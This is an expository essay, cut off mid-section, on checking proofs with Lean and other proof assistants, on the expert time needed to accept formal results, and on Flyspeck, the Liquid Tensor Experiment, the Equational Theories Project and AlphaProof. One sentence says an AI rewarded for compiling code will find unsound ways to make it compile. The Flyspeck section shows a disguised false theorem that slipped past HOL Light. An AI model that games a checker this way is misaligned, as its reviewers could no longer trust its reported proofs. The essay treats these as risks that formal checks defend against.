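# Formal theorem proving and the cost of expert checking

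## How a proof assistant divides the checking between expert and machine

Formal theorem proving means writing definitions, statements and proofs in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. The software for this is called a proof assistant, and translating ordinary mathematics into its language is called formalization. Mizar, Isabelle/HOL and Rocq are long-established proof assistants. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving software correct, has become the usual choice for AI systems that do mathematics.

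Journal referees still check most mathematics by reading the paper and trying to follow the argument. This takes much longer when a paper is long or difficult, and in a narrow specialty only a handful of people may be able to do it. Authors also have trouble checking their own work. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a cycle familiar to mathematicians, in which a tiny error invalidates a proof that looked complete and the repairs uncover more errors.

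AI models now write proofs too, which adds to the proofs that referees must check. WinBuzzer's *Leiden Declaration* (2026), a news report on a public warning by mathematicians, describes model output that is plausible, unreliable and hard to tell from a correct proof. Correct output also takes work to evaluate. Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth have proved new results with the help of a language model, and according to *Could A.I. be good for scientists but bad for science?* (2026), they worry that the effort needed to write correct papers is falling faster than the effort needed to judge their importance. Anyone who must approve the work of an AI system that writes more than people can read faces the same problem as a referee.

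A proof assistant takes over the part of the checking that grows with the proof. A mathematician writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* said that, given a formal proof, she would only need to understand the technical terms in the theorem statement. Vergo and Rute (2025), on the Lean community's chat server, discussed a template that separates the statement from the proof. Rute liked it because the "referee" then checks only the statement and the definitions it uses. If the mathematician and Rute are right, the expert checking cost of a result stays flat as proofs get longer or harder. This cost is the hours of qualified human attention the result needs before people accept it, excluding computing time and the labour of producing the proof.

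### From definitions to the kernel

A Lean file holds definitions, statements and proofs in a single language. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, give a small complete example about the one-time pad, a cipher that combines each bit of a message with one bit of a secret key. With some of the names changed, it runs:

```
def bxor : Bool → Bool → Bool
  | true, true => false
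  | false, false => false
  | _, _ => true
def enc (msg key : Bool) : Bool := bxor msg key
theorem enc_twice (msg key : Bool) : enc (enc msg key) key = msg := by
  cases msg <;> cases key <;> rfl
```

`Bool` is the type with two values, true and false. The function `bxor` ("exclusive or") takes two `Bool` values and returns false if they agree and true if they differ. The function `enc` encrypts a one-bit message `msg` with a one-bit key `key`. The statement to be proved is that encrypting any `msg` twice with the same `key` gives back `msg`, and everything after `:= by` is the proof.

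The proof consists of tactics, which are small programs that build proofs. `cases msg` splits the problem into the case where `msg` is true and the case where it is false, and `cases key` splits each of those again. The symbol `<;>` applies the next tactic to every goal still open. `rfl` closes each of the four remaining goals by computing both sides and finding the same value. Larger tactics run long searches through libraries of known facts, and an AI prover (a system that searches for formal proofs of given statements) can combine thousands of tactics.

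Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes how Lean processes this text before the final check. Lean first parses the file, then expands abbreviations, then elaborates the result, which means translating it from the rich language people type into a much simpler core language. For a theorem, this produces a proof term, a single object that contains the complete proof.

Lean's logic, a form of dependent type theory, treats a proposition as a type and a proof of it as a term of that type. A proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If "n is odd" means that n = 2k + 1 for some natural number k, then a proof that 3 is odd is a pair containing the number 1 and a proof that 3 = 2·1 + 1. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a term has the claimed type. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura (2026) shows that if the pair contains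 2 instead of 1, Lean rejects the proof at once, because 2·2 + 1 is 5.

The program that does this last check is the kernel. Freer and Subramanian put Lean's reference kernel at about 8,000 lines of code. Course notes from Brown University, *LoVeXX ALookUnderTheHood Demo*, describe its algorithm as slow, simple and reliable, and stress that the elaborator must submit every new declaration to it, regardless of earlier steps. *Type Checking in Lean 4* connects this design with the "de Bruijn criterion", named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. A proof assistant meets this criterion when even its most complicated search procedures produce proof terms in a small kernel language. A bug in a tactic can then waste time or produce a term that the kernel rejects, but it cannot by itself turn a false statement into a theorem. The check is therefore the same whether the proof came from a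 professor, a tactic or a language model. Freer and Subramanian compare the proof term to a cryptographic certificate, which a verifier can accept from a party it has no reason to trust.

Every proof rests on axioms, and mathematics in Lean ordinarily uses three. Propositional extensionality (`propext`) makes logically equivalent propositions equal. Quotient soundness (`Quot.sound`) lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, as when they build the integers from pairs of natural numbers. Choice (`Classical.choice`) supplies an element of any type known to have one. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which a user can write in place of any missing proof while sketching the rest. It relies on a further axiom, `sorryAx`, from which anything follows. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, so it reveals any hidden `sorry`. Freer and Subramanian report that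 their one-time-pad theorem depends only on `propext`.

### What the reader must still understand

In the example above, a reader has to understand the first six lines, and the kernel checks the seventh. If the proof were ten thousand lines long, with hundreds of its own definitions and lemmas, the reader would still need to understand only those six, because a definition used only inside the proof doesn't affect what the theorem means.

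The five lines of definitions matter as much as the statement. If `enc msg key` were defined as `msg`, "encryption" would leave the message unchanged and the cipher would be worthless, but the theorem would still be true and the same proof would pass. The term "theorem statement" therefore covers the formal sentence and every definition it depends on, including definitions several layers down. Even with the correct definitions, the theorem does not establish that the cipher is secure. Proving that would require a different statement.

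A misformalization is a formal statement that fails to express what its author or reader intended, and the kernel cannot detect one. Freer and Subramanian list the usual causes: a definition that describes the wrong object, a sentence subtly different from the intended one, a forgotten side condition, and a library convention that hides a boundary case. Their example of the last is the derivative. Mathlib, Lean's main library, sets the derivative of a function to 0 wherever no derivative exists, so that the operation always returns a number. It can then state the school rule that the derivative of xᵖ is p·xᵖ⁻¹ without conditions. The square root of x has no derivative at x = 0, yet the rule still "holds" there in Lean because both sides are 0 by convention. A second version of the rule requires that x is nonzero or p is at least 1. A reader who doesn't know the library well enough to look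 for this version may think the first says much more than it does.

*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents formalized mathematics from the literature (autoformalization). In several cases the proof was formally valid, but the statement had drifted away from the intended one. The project relied on human reviewers to catch this drift by reading a blueprint, an informal outline of the definitions and lemmas, for its mathematical meaning. Freer and Subramanian recommend a few further habits, such as proving easy consequences of a definition to test whether it behaves as expected, and having someone other than the author read the formal statement before anyone starts on a proof. All of these checks take expert time, but that time is spent on the statement and doesn't increase with the length of the proof.

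### Mathlib and the length of formal proofs

Most theorems, such as those about prime numbers or continuous functions, use definitions that other people wrote. In Lean, these definitions nearly always come from Mathlib, a shared library that volunteers build and review. In March 2026, by Freer and Subramanian's count, it held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors. A contribution must pass automatic tests and then human review, and the review matters. Rute, Van de Velde and Buzzard (2025) discussed faulty proofs that would apparently have passed Mathlib's automatic tests under an older version of Lean, but not its review.

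The library reduces how much an expert has to read. An expert who already knows that Mathlib's definition of a prime number is sound need not examine it again for each new theorem about primes. Where the library has gaps, someone must write the missing definitions and someone else must vet them. According to Freer and Subramanian, frontier projects routinely build such groundwork before they can state their target theorem. De Moura estimates that Mathlib is fewer than 1,000 definitions short of full coverage of modern research mathematics. If he is right, the gap is shrinking, but closing it could still require experts to read close to a thousand research-level definitions carefully.

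Formal proofs are usually longer than the human proofs they follow, and the ratio of the two lengths is called the de Bruijn factor. De Bruijn, who worked on the early proof assistant Automath, thought the ratio might be as large as 10 or 20 but stayed constant throughout a book. In *The De Bruijn Factor*, Wiedijk compressed both texts before comparing them, so that long variable names and blank space would not distort the ratio. A textbook on the foundations of arithmetic came to 42 kilobytes compressed and its Automath version to 155, a factor of 3.7. Two texts formalized in Mizar had factors of 3.1 and 4.1.

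Four has been the usual figure ever since, but reported values vary widely. *Formalising New Mathematics in Isabelle* (2025) reports 5.6 for a recent result in Ramsey theory, and a comparison that Carneiro and Chen (2020) discussed for one short Lean proof works out at about 5. Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson (2026), in *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL*, got below 1, mainly because earlier projects had already formalized the background theory. *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL* (2020) gives 20 or more for one proof and calls the measure "highly inexact". A reader's comment under the blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) cites factors of around 1,000 for some results about Turing machines. Wiedijk's web page, *The "de Bruijn factor"*, suggests that values cluster around four because people tend to pick texts that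 suit their system.

Page counts are also a poor predictor of the length of the formal proof in large AI-written projects. In *FormaTheoria* (2026), which works towards a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, one single-page section of the source took 5,034 lines of Lean and another took 103,572.

Such figures would alarm a human referee who had to read a proof twenty times as long, but they hardly matter for the division of labour in Lean, because the machine checks the extra lines. The de Bruijn factor does affect the work of producing the formal proof, which for decades was the obstacle. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* cites a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes about forty hours. Few mathematicians would spend that long to save a referee an afternoon. AI systems have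 now drastically reduced this work, which is why the work that remains, the expert's reading, deserves attention.

### Lean's escalating checks

A user can rely on the kernel's approval only with good reason to believe that the kernel checked the proof and that the theorem it approved is the one on the screen. How much care this takes depends on where the proof came from. Lean's reference manual separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead or to exploit bugs, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Freer and Subramanian concede that a model may not intend to deceive, but a system rewarded when its code compiles will find ways, sound or unsound, to make it compile. The manual sets out four checks of increasing strength.

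| Check | What it guards against | What the user still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | An unfinished proof or a `sorry` in the theorem itself; honest bugs in tactics | Honest libraries, with no unsound axioms and no gaps in earlier results |
| `#print axioms` | A `sorry` or a custom axiom anywhere beneath the theorem | Honest libraries |
| lean4checker, which replays the stored proofs through the kernel | Bugs in how Lean manages the kernel's state; code that slips in unchecked theorems | No cunning attacker among the library authors |
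| Comparator, with an outside checker | Actively malicious proofs; a bug in one checker that the other does not share | A correct trusted statement file, a secure sandbox, a sound logic |

Every row depends on the formal statement meaning what its reader takes it to mean. Even for comparator, the manual lists human error in the statement file among the remaining risks. It advises anyone in doubt to investigate all the definitions involved, especially custom notation, because Lean lets users give familiar symbols new meanings.

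The first three checks are also vulnerable to a hostile proof. Tactics are programs, and a program can do anything on the computer that runs it, so just building the proof could corrupt the machine and make any later report of success unreliable. Comparator removes this vulnerability by keeping the statement and the proof separate from the start.

According to the documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, the person who wants a result writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. Whoever claims to have a proof supplies a solution file with the same theorem and the proof. A short configuration file names the theorems and lists the permitted axioms, normally the standard three. Comparator builds each file inside a sandbox, which restricts access to the rest of the computer, then exports the results as plain data and compares them. Every definition that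 the challenge's statement uses must be the same in the solution. In the one-time-pad example, a solution that replaced `enc` with a function returning the bare message would fail this check, even though its proof is valid. Next, Comparator confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms. Finally, it replays the whole solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, through nanoda, a separately written checker in another programming language. The second checker guards against kernel bugs. Lean (2026) records one that was repaired in July 2026 and did not affect Comparator.

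Some proofs cannot go through this process. For heavy calculations, Lean can run compiled code instead of working inside the kernel, which Freer and Subramanian say can be 10,000 times faster. The proof then relies on an extra axiom that the compiler got the answer right, and outside checkers cannot confirm that it did.

Comparator's automatic tests are also not enough when the challenge leaves a definition open for the solver to fill in. In the documentation's example, the solver must supply a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. The questioner hopes for the answer "true" or "false", but a solver can answer with the Riemann hypothesis itself, prove the equivalence in one step, and pass every automatic test. For challenges of this kind, the documentation requires an additional verifier, possibly a human, to look at the answer.

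### A rough account of the cost

No published source gives the formulas below, which are a simplification made here so that cases can be compared. Refereeing a proof of length L costs about

r × L

expert hours, where r is the number of hours per page and is higher for harder mathematics. Accepting a result by formal checking costs about

s + D + K/N

expert hours. Here s is the time to read the statement itself and D is the time to read those definitions beneath it that no one has vetted yet. K is the cost of vetting the kernel, comparator and the library, and N is the number of results that share it. The length L is absent from the second formula, and this absence is the whole case for a flat cost.

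Suppose a referee needs 1.5 hours a page. For formal checking, suppose the statement takes 1 hour, the new definitions take 6, and vetting the common tools takes 2,000 hours, spread over 1,000 results. Formal checking then takes 1 + 6 + 2 = 9 hours, whether the paper has 4, 20 or 200 pages. Refereeing takes 6, 30 and 300 hours respectively, so it is faster only for the four-page paper. If only 20 results shared the tools, each would account for 100 hours of vetting, and formal checking would take 107 hours. That is more than refereeing the 20-page paper takes, but still far less than refereeing the 200-page one.

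The comparison makes formal checking look better than it is in one respect. A referee also judges whether a result is new, interesting and well explained, whereas the second formula covers only correctness. The formula also assumes that s and D do not grow with difficulty, but whether they do depends on the theorem. A hard proof may settle a statement that any student can read, or one that rests on many layers of recent definitions.

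Even if the expert time per result stays flat, the total grows with the number of results. For N results it is N × (s + D) + K, so with the same invented numbers 1,000 results take 9,000 expert hours and 10,000 take 72,000, roughly the working year of forty people. The shared term K accounts for only 2,000 of those 72,000 hours, and the rest is reading. Reusing definitions would reduce the reading. If the average time on new ones fell from 6 hours to half an hour, the 10,000 results would need 17,000 hours. An AI system that produced thousands of theorems, each with its own new definitions, would raise the total even if every proof were perfect.

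Mathematics is unusually well suited to keeping these terms small. Its statements can be written in an exact language, so experts may disagree about whether a statement is the right one, but not about what counts as a proof of it. Checking a proof takes little time compared with finding one, since the kernel mechanically checks a finished proof that may have taken months to find. Mathematicians also share definitions more than most professions do, so once a definition has been vetted, everyone can rely on it.

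Once a reader accepts the mathematical definition of a prime number, there is nothing outside the definition to compare it with. Engineers, however, can compare a formal model with a real program. Amazon's authorization language Cedar, which decides who may do what in a computer system, has a model in Lean of about 1,700 lines, with 5,700 lines of proofs. Freer and Subramanian credit the model with finding four bugs that testing had missed. Customers run a separate program, written in 15,700 lines of Rust. Because the proofs cover only the model, Cedar's engineers run 100 million automated tests every night to compare the program with it.

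## Formalization by human teams: Flyspeck, the Liquid Tensor Experiment and the Equational Theories Project

People wrote formal proofs by hand for decades before AI systems could. Their projects let us examine the labour of producing such a proof separately from the expert time needed to accept it. Flyspeck, one of the longest of these proofs, was written because referees could not fully verify the original proof of the Kepler conjecture.

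### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The pyramid fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof made up of about 300 pages of text and three computer programs. One program listed every pattern of neighbouring balls that a counterexample could have, and the other two checked the many inequalities that ruled these patterns out.

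Twelve referees examined the proof for the *Annals of Mathematics*. According to Adams's *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), after five years they had found no error but would say only that they were "99% certain" it was correct. The message *formal proofs*, on the FOM mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, quotes the editor Robert MacPherson's explanation that the referees had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". MacPherson also passed on a comparison with experimental science, where a referee can test a paper for consistency but cannot certify that the experiment is correct. Jeffrey Lagarias, quoted in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), similarly said that the referees checked many specific assertions in detail and found them essentially correct every time. This convinced them that the approach was sound, but they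 had not checked every step.

At the 1.5 hours a page assumed earlier, one person could referee 300 pages in 450 hours, or about three months, yet twelve people had years and did not finish. Part of the reason is that a rate per page leaves out the computer code, but a proof can also be so long that experts give up before they reach a verdict. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the full proof appeared nearly eight years after he and Ferguson had submitted it.

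### Twenty work-years to produce a formal proof

Hales announced in January 2003 that he would have the whole proof checked by machine, in a project he called Flyspeck. He says he wanted this partly to bypass the referees. The project ended in 2014, after about 20 work-years, with half a million lines of proof script. Georges Gonthier's 2005 formal proof of the four-colour theorem has about 50,000 lines. Most of Flyspeck is in HOL Light, a proof assistant whose kernel has only a few hundred lines of code.

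Hales split the text of the proof into about 700 lemmas, put a cash bounty on each, and assigned them to anyone who asked. About ten people earned bounties. The main groups worked in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi. Hales spent much of his time on ordinary mathematics. Each week he asked whether revising the proof or formalizing the existing version would help the project more, and until shortly before the end he favored revising. At one point his revised text had grown to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. Then Christian Marchal found a better way of cutting space into cells, which made the text much shorter but the calculations longer.

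Much of the remaining effort was tedious. HOL Light users usually have to cite an existing theorem by name to use it, and Hales recorded about ten thousand of his own searches for such names. He also had to prove facts about an old Java program, which he describes as very unpleasant. He had written the program with no thought of formalization, and others had since translated it through two further languages. Alexey Solovyev rewrote basic arithmetic so that HOL Light could prove nearly a thousand inequalities as theorems. Even so, the proofs took about 5,000 processor-hours. A second run on different machines took 9,370 and gave identical results.

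Hales and colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors during the formalization, as well as one significant error in the hardest part of the text. They also found a bug in the Java program, though it happened not to affect the 1998 proof. Because the mathematics changed so much, they do not claim to have verified the original proof. That matters to a historian of the proof, but someone who only wants to know whether Kepler was right can still accept the theorem.

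### What the auditor read

Hales and his colleagues deliberately made the final statement easy to read. A packing, in their version, is a set V of points, the centres of balls of radius 1, such that any two different points are at least 2 apart. The theorem is that for every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

number of points of V within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + c·r².

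Dividing both sides by r³ recovers the familiar claim. A ball of radius 1 has volume 4π/3 and a spherical container of radius r has volume 4πr³/3, so the number of balls divided by r³ is the share of the container that they fill, apart from some balls that cross the edge. The right-hand side becomes π/√18 + c/r, and c/r approaches zero as the container grows. The formula needs this correction because balls can fill more than 74% of a small container. When r = 1, for example, a single ball fills the container.

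The usual definition of density involves volumes, and a formal definition of volume rests on measure theory. Hales counted points instead, which removed measure theory from the statement. He notes that a cubical container would also have removed π. He spent production time to reduce D, the time a reader needs for the definitions beneath the statement.

Adams, who had worked on Flyspeck, thought that someone should check what such projects had really proved, because running the proof scripts would not reveal a wrong statement, a contradictory axiom or an exploited flaw in the proof assistant. He therefore partially audited the main text of Flyspeck.

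He first reran the scripts, which took about 3.5 hours on a modest computer. He then exported the logical steps as data and replayed them in HOL Zero, a separate proof assistant designed to be easy to trust. The replay took about six hours. He then looked at the settings that control how formulas appear on the screen, and at the list of axioms, to which Flyspeck had added none. He read the formal statement of the Kepler conjecture, worked out why it agrees with the informal one, and read the definition of a packing. He stopped there and listed some definitions that a full audit would still have to cover, such as those of distance, a ball and the number of elements in a set.

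Adams reports machine times but not his own hours, so the audit doesn't show how much expert time the checking took. He also points out that the audit isn't independent, because he was involved in Flyspeck. The theorem's statement and the definition of a packing fill a few lines each, and they rest on standard notions that many other theorems use. A specialist could probably read all of this in a day or two. The auditor didn't need to read any of the half a million lines of proof scripts.

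Adams printed a fragment of a script with a deliberate fault to show why he avoided the scripts, and challenged readers to find it. He had changed a power of 2 to a power of 4 in a trigonometric identity, which made it false, and HOL Light accepted the false version. The trick used an innocent-looking function elsewhere in the project that could pass off arbitrary data as a theorem. Adams doubted that a manager or auditor would notice the fault in a script of 5,000 lines. His export would have exposed it, because the false identity had no genuine logical steps behind it for a second system to replay. The danger was plausible because the project paid outsiders for each lemma.

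Comparator, described earlier, now gives Lean users a similar defence. Even a replay in a second system may share weaknesses with the original run. For example, both might rely on the same library for arithmetic with large numbers, as Chow (2025) observed in *Flyspecking Flyspeck*, a discussion named after an earlier paper by Adams.

The reading was short partly because Adams left out the hardest parts. Under the theorem he examined, the Kepler conjecture holds if three bodies of computer calculation are correct. He reviewed the conclusion but not the three assumptions, which are enormous when written out in full and would be "a mammoth task" to review. A reader can ignore an assumption once the machine has proved it and matched it with the main theorem. Flyspeck could not do this in a single run, because its proofs were spread over about 600 sessions and two proof assistants.

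For the inequalities, Hales and colleagues used software that computed a fingerprint of each theorem together with every definition and axiom behind it, and accepted a theorem from another session only if the fingerprints agreed. The proof of the list of possible ball patterns was in a different system, Isabelle, so a person translated the finished statement by hand into HOL Light, where it serves as an assumption. Hales calls this translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". An expert who wants to accept the whole result has to compare two versions of several technical definitions, which a proof of the same length in one system would not require.

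### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

The Kepler conjecture has a hard proof and a statement that anyone can picture. The same is true of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a project at Imperial College is now formalizing. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, offered the Lean community a theorem whose statement is itself hard to understand. He and Dustin Clausen had proved it as the technical core of a new approach to analysis and geometry. As *liquid tensor experiment*, the text of his challenge, states it, if 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1 are real numbers, S is a profinite set and V is a p-Banach space, then

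Extⁱ(M_p′(S), V) = 0 for all i ≥ 1.

Here M_p′(S) is a space of measures on S, and V is a space of vectors with an unusual rule for measuring their length. The group Ext¹(A, B) describes the ways of joining A and B into a larger object, and Ext^i(A, B) for larger i describes more complicated relations of the same kind. For i = 1, the theorem means that M_p′(S) and V can be joined only in the obvious way.

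Scholze thought this might be his most important theorem so far, but he was uneasy about the proof, which draws on several distant branches of mathematics. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, quote him as saying he had been "essentially unable to keep all the objects" in his "RAM" while looking for the proof. He expected readers to have the same trouble, so a referee's approval would not have reassured him much.

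Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz led the project. The team began by formalizing the statement they wanted to prove. By 20 January 2021, about six weeks after the challenge, Commelin (2021) had reported in *liquid tensor experiment*, a thread on the Lean chat server, that he, Topaz and Kevin Buzzard had finished this step and that the remaining work fell into two independent strands. The team finished the proof on 14 July 2022. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) names sixteen other people who helped to write it and credits Scholze with continuous mathematical support.

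That support went into producing the formal proof, because Scholze had to explain his argument to people who were writing it down in far more detail than a journal would require. Commelin and Patrick Massot edited and expanded his lecture notes into a blueprint, Scholze's *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2023). A blueprint of this kind outlines the definitions and lemmas and links each one to its formal counterpart. Flyspeck had also used a blueprint, a book in which Hales gave every lemma a random seven-letter code, such as OUIJTWY for a fact about the angles of a right triangle. He put the same codes in the proof scripts so that people could find a lemma after either text had changed. Massot's software for Lean shows contributors which results depend on which others, and so what they can work on next.

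### How contributors worked on parts of a proof

Lean's placeholder `sorry`, which a finished proof must not contain, was very useful while the proof was unfinished. The project needed to know, for example, that the condensed abelian groups, the main objects of Scholze's theory, form what algebraists call an abelian category, in which many standard methods are available. Somebody could write

```
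instance : abelian (Condensed Ab) := sorry
```

and everyone else could use those methods at once. Commelin and Topaz call each `sorry` a debt that someone must repay later. Whoever took on this one could break it into smaller debts, each with its own statement, and hand some of them to other people.

The Ext groups are a more complicated example. The team first stated `Ext` without a definition and listed a few properties it should have. Contributors could then prove theorems from those properties while somebody else worked on the definition. When the team later had to extend `Ext` from single objects to sequences of objects, Lean flagged each proof that the change had broken, and proofs that used only the listed properties still worked. Commelin and Topaz report that contributors did not need to remember, or even understand, the whole project and could choose pieces within their own field.

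A journal article written this way would be alarming, because there might be nobody who knew whether the pieces fitted together, but here Lean checked that they did. The final reader also did not need to worry about mistakes in intermediate lemmas. A wrongly stated lemma either could not be proved, did not help with the next step, or turned out to be a different true statement that worked just as well. Such a mistake might delay the team by a week, but it could not make the final theorem false. A mistake in the definitions used in the final statement, however, could change what the theorem says.

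### Testing a definition by its consequences

After the Liquid Tensor Experiment ended, its members joked that they might have accidentally defined Ext to be zero. They had proved that certain Ext groups are zero, so that definition would have made the theorem true but worthless. Nobody could rule this out by glancing at the code, because the theorem's statement depends on several thousand definitions, most of them from Mathlib.

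The team answered it with a folder of examples. Each is a short formal statement about one of the notions in the theorem, with a proof that the kernel has checked. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* explains the folder to mathematicians who have hardly used Lean.

For Ext, the team proved a standard early exercise, that Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) is isomorphic to ℤ/n. Here ℤ/n is the group of whole numbers that wrap around after n, like hours on a clock. For n = 2, the result means that two copies of ℤ/2 can be joined into a group of four elements in exactly two ways. One gives ℤ/4, and the other gives the group of pairs of elements of ℤ/2. If the team had defined Ext as zero, the definition would have allowed only one way, and Lean would have rejected any attempt to prove the example.

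The team tested the real numbers more strictly, by proving that Lean's version forms an ordered field in which every non-empty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound, and that any other such field is an exact copy of it. A reader who accepts this description of the real numbers therefore needn't know how Lean constructs them. For p-Banach spaces, the examples confirm that multiplying a vector by a number λ multiplies its length by |λ|ᵖ, and they include a well-known space of sequences.

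Reading such examples takes less work than reading the definitions. A definition refers to other definitions, which refer to still others, and a careful reader has to follow them all, whereas an example can be stated using notions the reader already trusts. Library definitions are also often very general, to suit later users, so a specialist may not recognize a familiar object in them, but the examples use the specialist's own language. And since the kernel has checked that the examples follow from the definitions, the reader only has to decide whether they are the right facts.

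As an illustration with invented numbers, reading 3,000 definitions at five minutes each would take 250 hours, while reading 50 examples at ten minutes each would take a little over 8. Nobody seems to have timed real readers, and someone new to Lean would need longer for the examples.

Commelin and Topaz call this kind of reasoning an inference to the best explanation, and compare it to deciding that something is a duck because it looks, swims and quacks like one. The calculation with ℤ/n rules out the definition that makes every Ext group zero, but some other faulty definition could still pass it. To reduce this risk, the team also proved a general property that determines the Ext groups completely. That property uses another technical notion that Mathlib lacked at the time, so a sceptic has to read one more definition in the project's own files.

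The examples are also more persuasive because people wrote the proof. Commelin and Topaz observe that honest mathematicians work with a mental picture of the objects they are formalizing, and that a badly wrong definition would soon conflict with it. They mention evil contributors only as a thought experiment. A reader who had to assume bad faith would want tests that determine an object completely, as the test for the real numbers does, or would have to read the definitions.

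### Proofs from strangers

In an ordinary collaboration, each author has to trust the others, because one bad lemma can ruin the paper. If each of twenty contributors independently has a 99% chance of making no serious mistake, the chance that all twenty parts are sound is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and it falls with each added contributor. Mathematicians therefore tend to work in small groups of people who know each other's abilities.

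A proof assistant removes most of this difficulty. Hales wrote of Flyspeck that a formal proof of any lemma advances the project, no matter who produced it or how. The person in charge has to check that the lemma's statement has not changed and that the kernel accepts the proof, and both checks can be automated. This works only if contributors can't get around the kernel, as Adams's doctored identity shows.

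The formalization of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture shows how much faster such collaborations had become. The conjecture, due to Katalin Marton, concerns sets that grow little under addition. The first proof covered the case where the set A consists of strings of zeros and ones of a fixed length, added digit by digit without carrying. If the sums of pairs from A form a set at most K times as large as A, then shifted copies of some subgroup no larger than A will cover A, and the number of copies needed grows no faster than a fixed power of K. Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved this in a 33-page paper. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*, a post on a personal blog, reports that Tao then led a team that formalized the main result while the paper was still new.

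Flyspeck started five years after Hales announced his proof and ended sixteen years after the announcement. The two proofs differ greatly in length, so comparing the projects' timelines shows little about how much of the gain came from better tools. Tao's team produced its formal proof fast enough that formal checking could keep pace with the research, but what a reader must do to accept the result stayed much the same as for Kepler's conjecture. For the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem, the reader has to understand finite sets, sums, subgroups and one inequality.

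### Twenty-two million results from one template

The Equational Theories Project, also a large online collaboration that included Tao, produced so many theorems that nobody could have read even their statements. It dealt with magmas, which are sets with an operation, written here as ◇, that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The operation need not obey any rule. An equational law is an equation that must hold for all elements, such as the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x.

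In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) determined which of the 4,694 simplest laws imply which others, answering all 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. They used a mixture of human and automated proofs, and Lean checked every answer.

Some of the answers are easy. The law x ◇ y = z ◇ w means that the operation always gives the same result, so it implies the commutative law. To show that one law does not imply another, it is enough to find a magma that satisfies the first but not the second. For example, the game of rock, paper, scissors shows that the commutative law does not imply the associative law. Let x ◇ y be the winner of x and y, and let x ◇ x be x. This operation is commutative because the order of the players doesn't matter. It is not associative, because (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors is scissors, but rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) is rock.

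A single magma can refute many implications at once. One that obeyed 1,000 of the laws and broke the other 3,694 would refute 3,694,000. Proofs of implications also combine, because if one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third. Hard cases remained, and for some of them the participants had to invent new kinds of magma.

Accepting the results takes far less work, since every one of them has one of two forms:

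- every magma that obeys law A also obeys law B;
- some magma obeys law A and breaks law B.

An expert reads this template once, together with the definitions of a magma and of what it means to obey a law. A program can then insert the laws. If the expert needed ten hours (an invented figure) to be sure of the template and the program, that would be less than two thousandths of a second for each of the 22 million results. Reading all 4,694 laws at a minute each would add 78 hours, or about a hundredth of a second per result. Someone who cares about only one implication can read just the two laws involved.

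In the earlier formula for the total cost, N × (s + D) + K, nearly all of s and D moves here into K, which all the results share. This depends on the results having the same form. In most research mathematics they don't, so a researcher who proves ten theorems usually needs ten different statements.

A mistake in a shared template affects every theorem stated with it. Bolan and colleagues studied finite magmas separately, because one law can imply another in every finite magma but not in some infinite one. If someone had accidentally included the word "finite" in the template, the kernel would have accepted correct proofs of the wrong theorems, and all 22 million results would have meant something different from what readers supposed. Testing the template on familiar cases, as the Liquid Tensor team tested its definitions, would catch this error only if the cases were well chosen. The rock,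 paper, scissors example would not reveal it, since that magma is finite. An expert would have to think of a pair of laws for which the implication holds only in the finite case.

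## AlphaProof at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2024, AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, solved three problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for secondary-school students. It had learned from about 80 million formal statements that an AI model had written. Many of them differed in meaning from the problems the model was translating, and they had no common template like the one that let readers accept all 22 million results of the Equational Theories Project. The three proofs do answer the contest's questions, because people had written the formal versions of those problems by hand.

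Google DeepMind announced the result in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the method in *Nature* more than a year later, as *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025).

### A million problems in eighty million versions

DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, but a prover also needs statements to prove, and people had written too few in Lean. The AlphaProof team therefore gathered about a million problems in ordinary language and trained Gemini, Google's language model, to translate them into Lean. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release for the paper, reports 80 million formal statements, about 80 for each problem.

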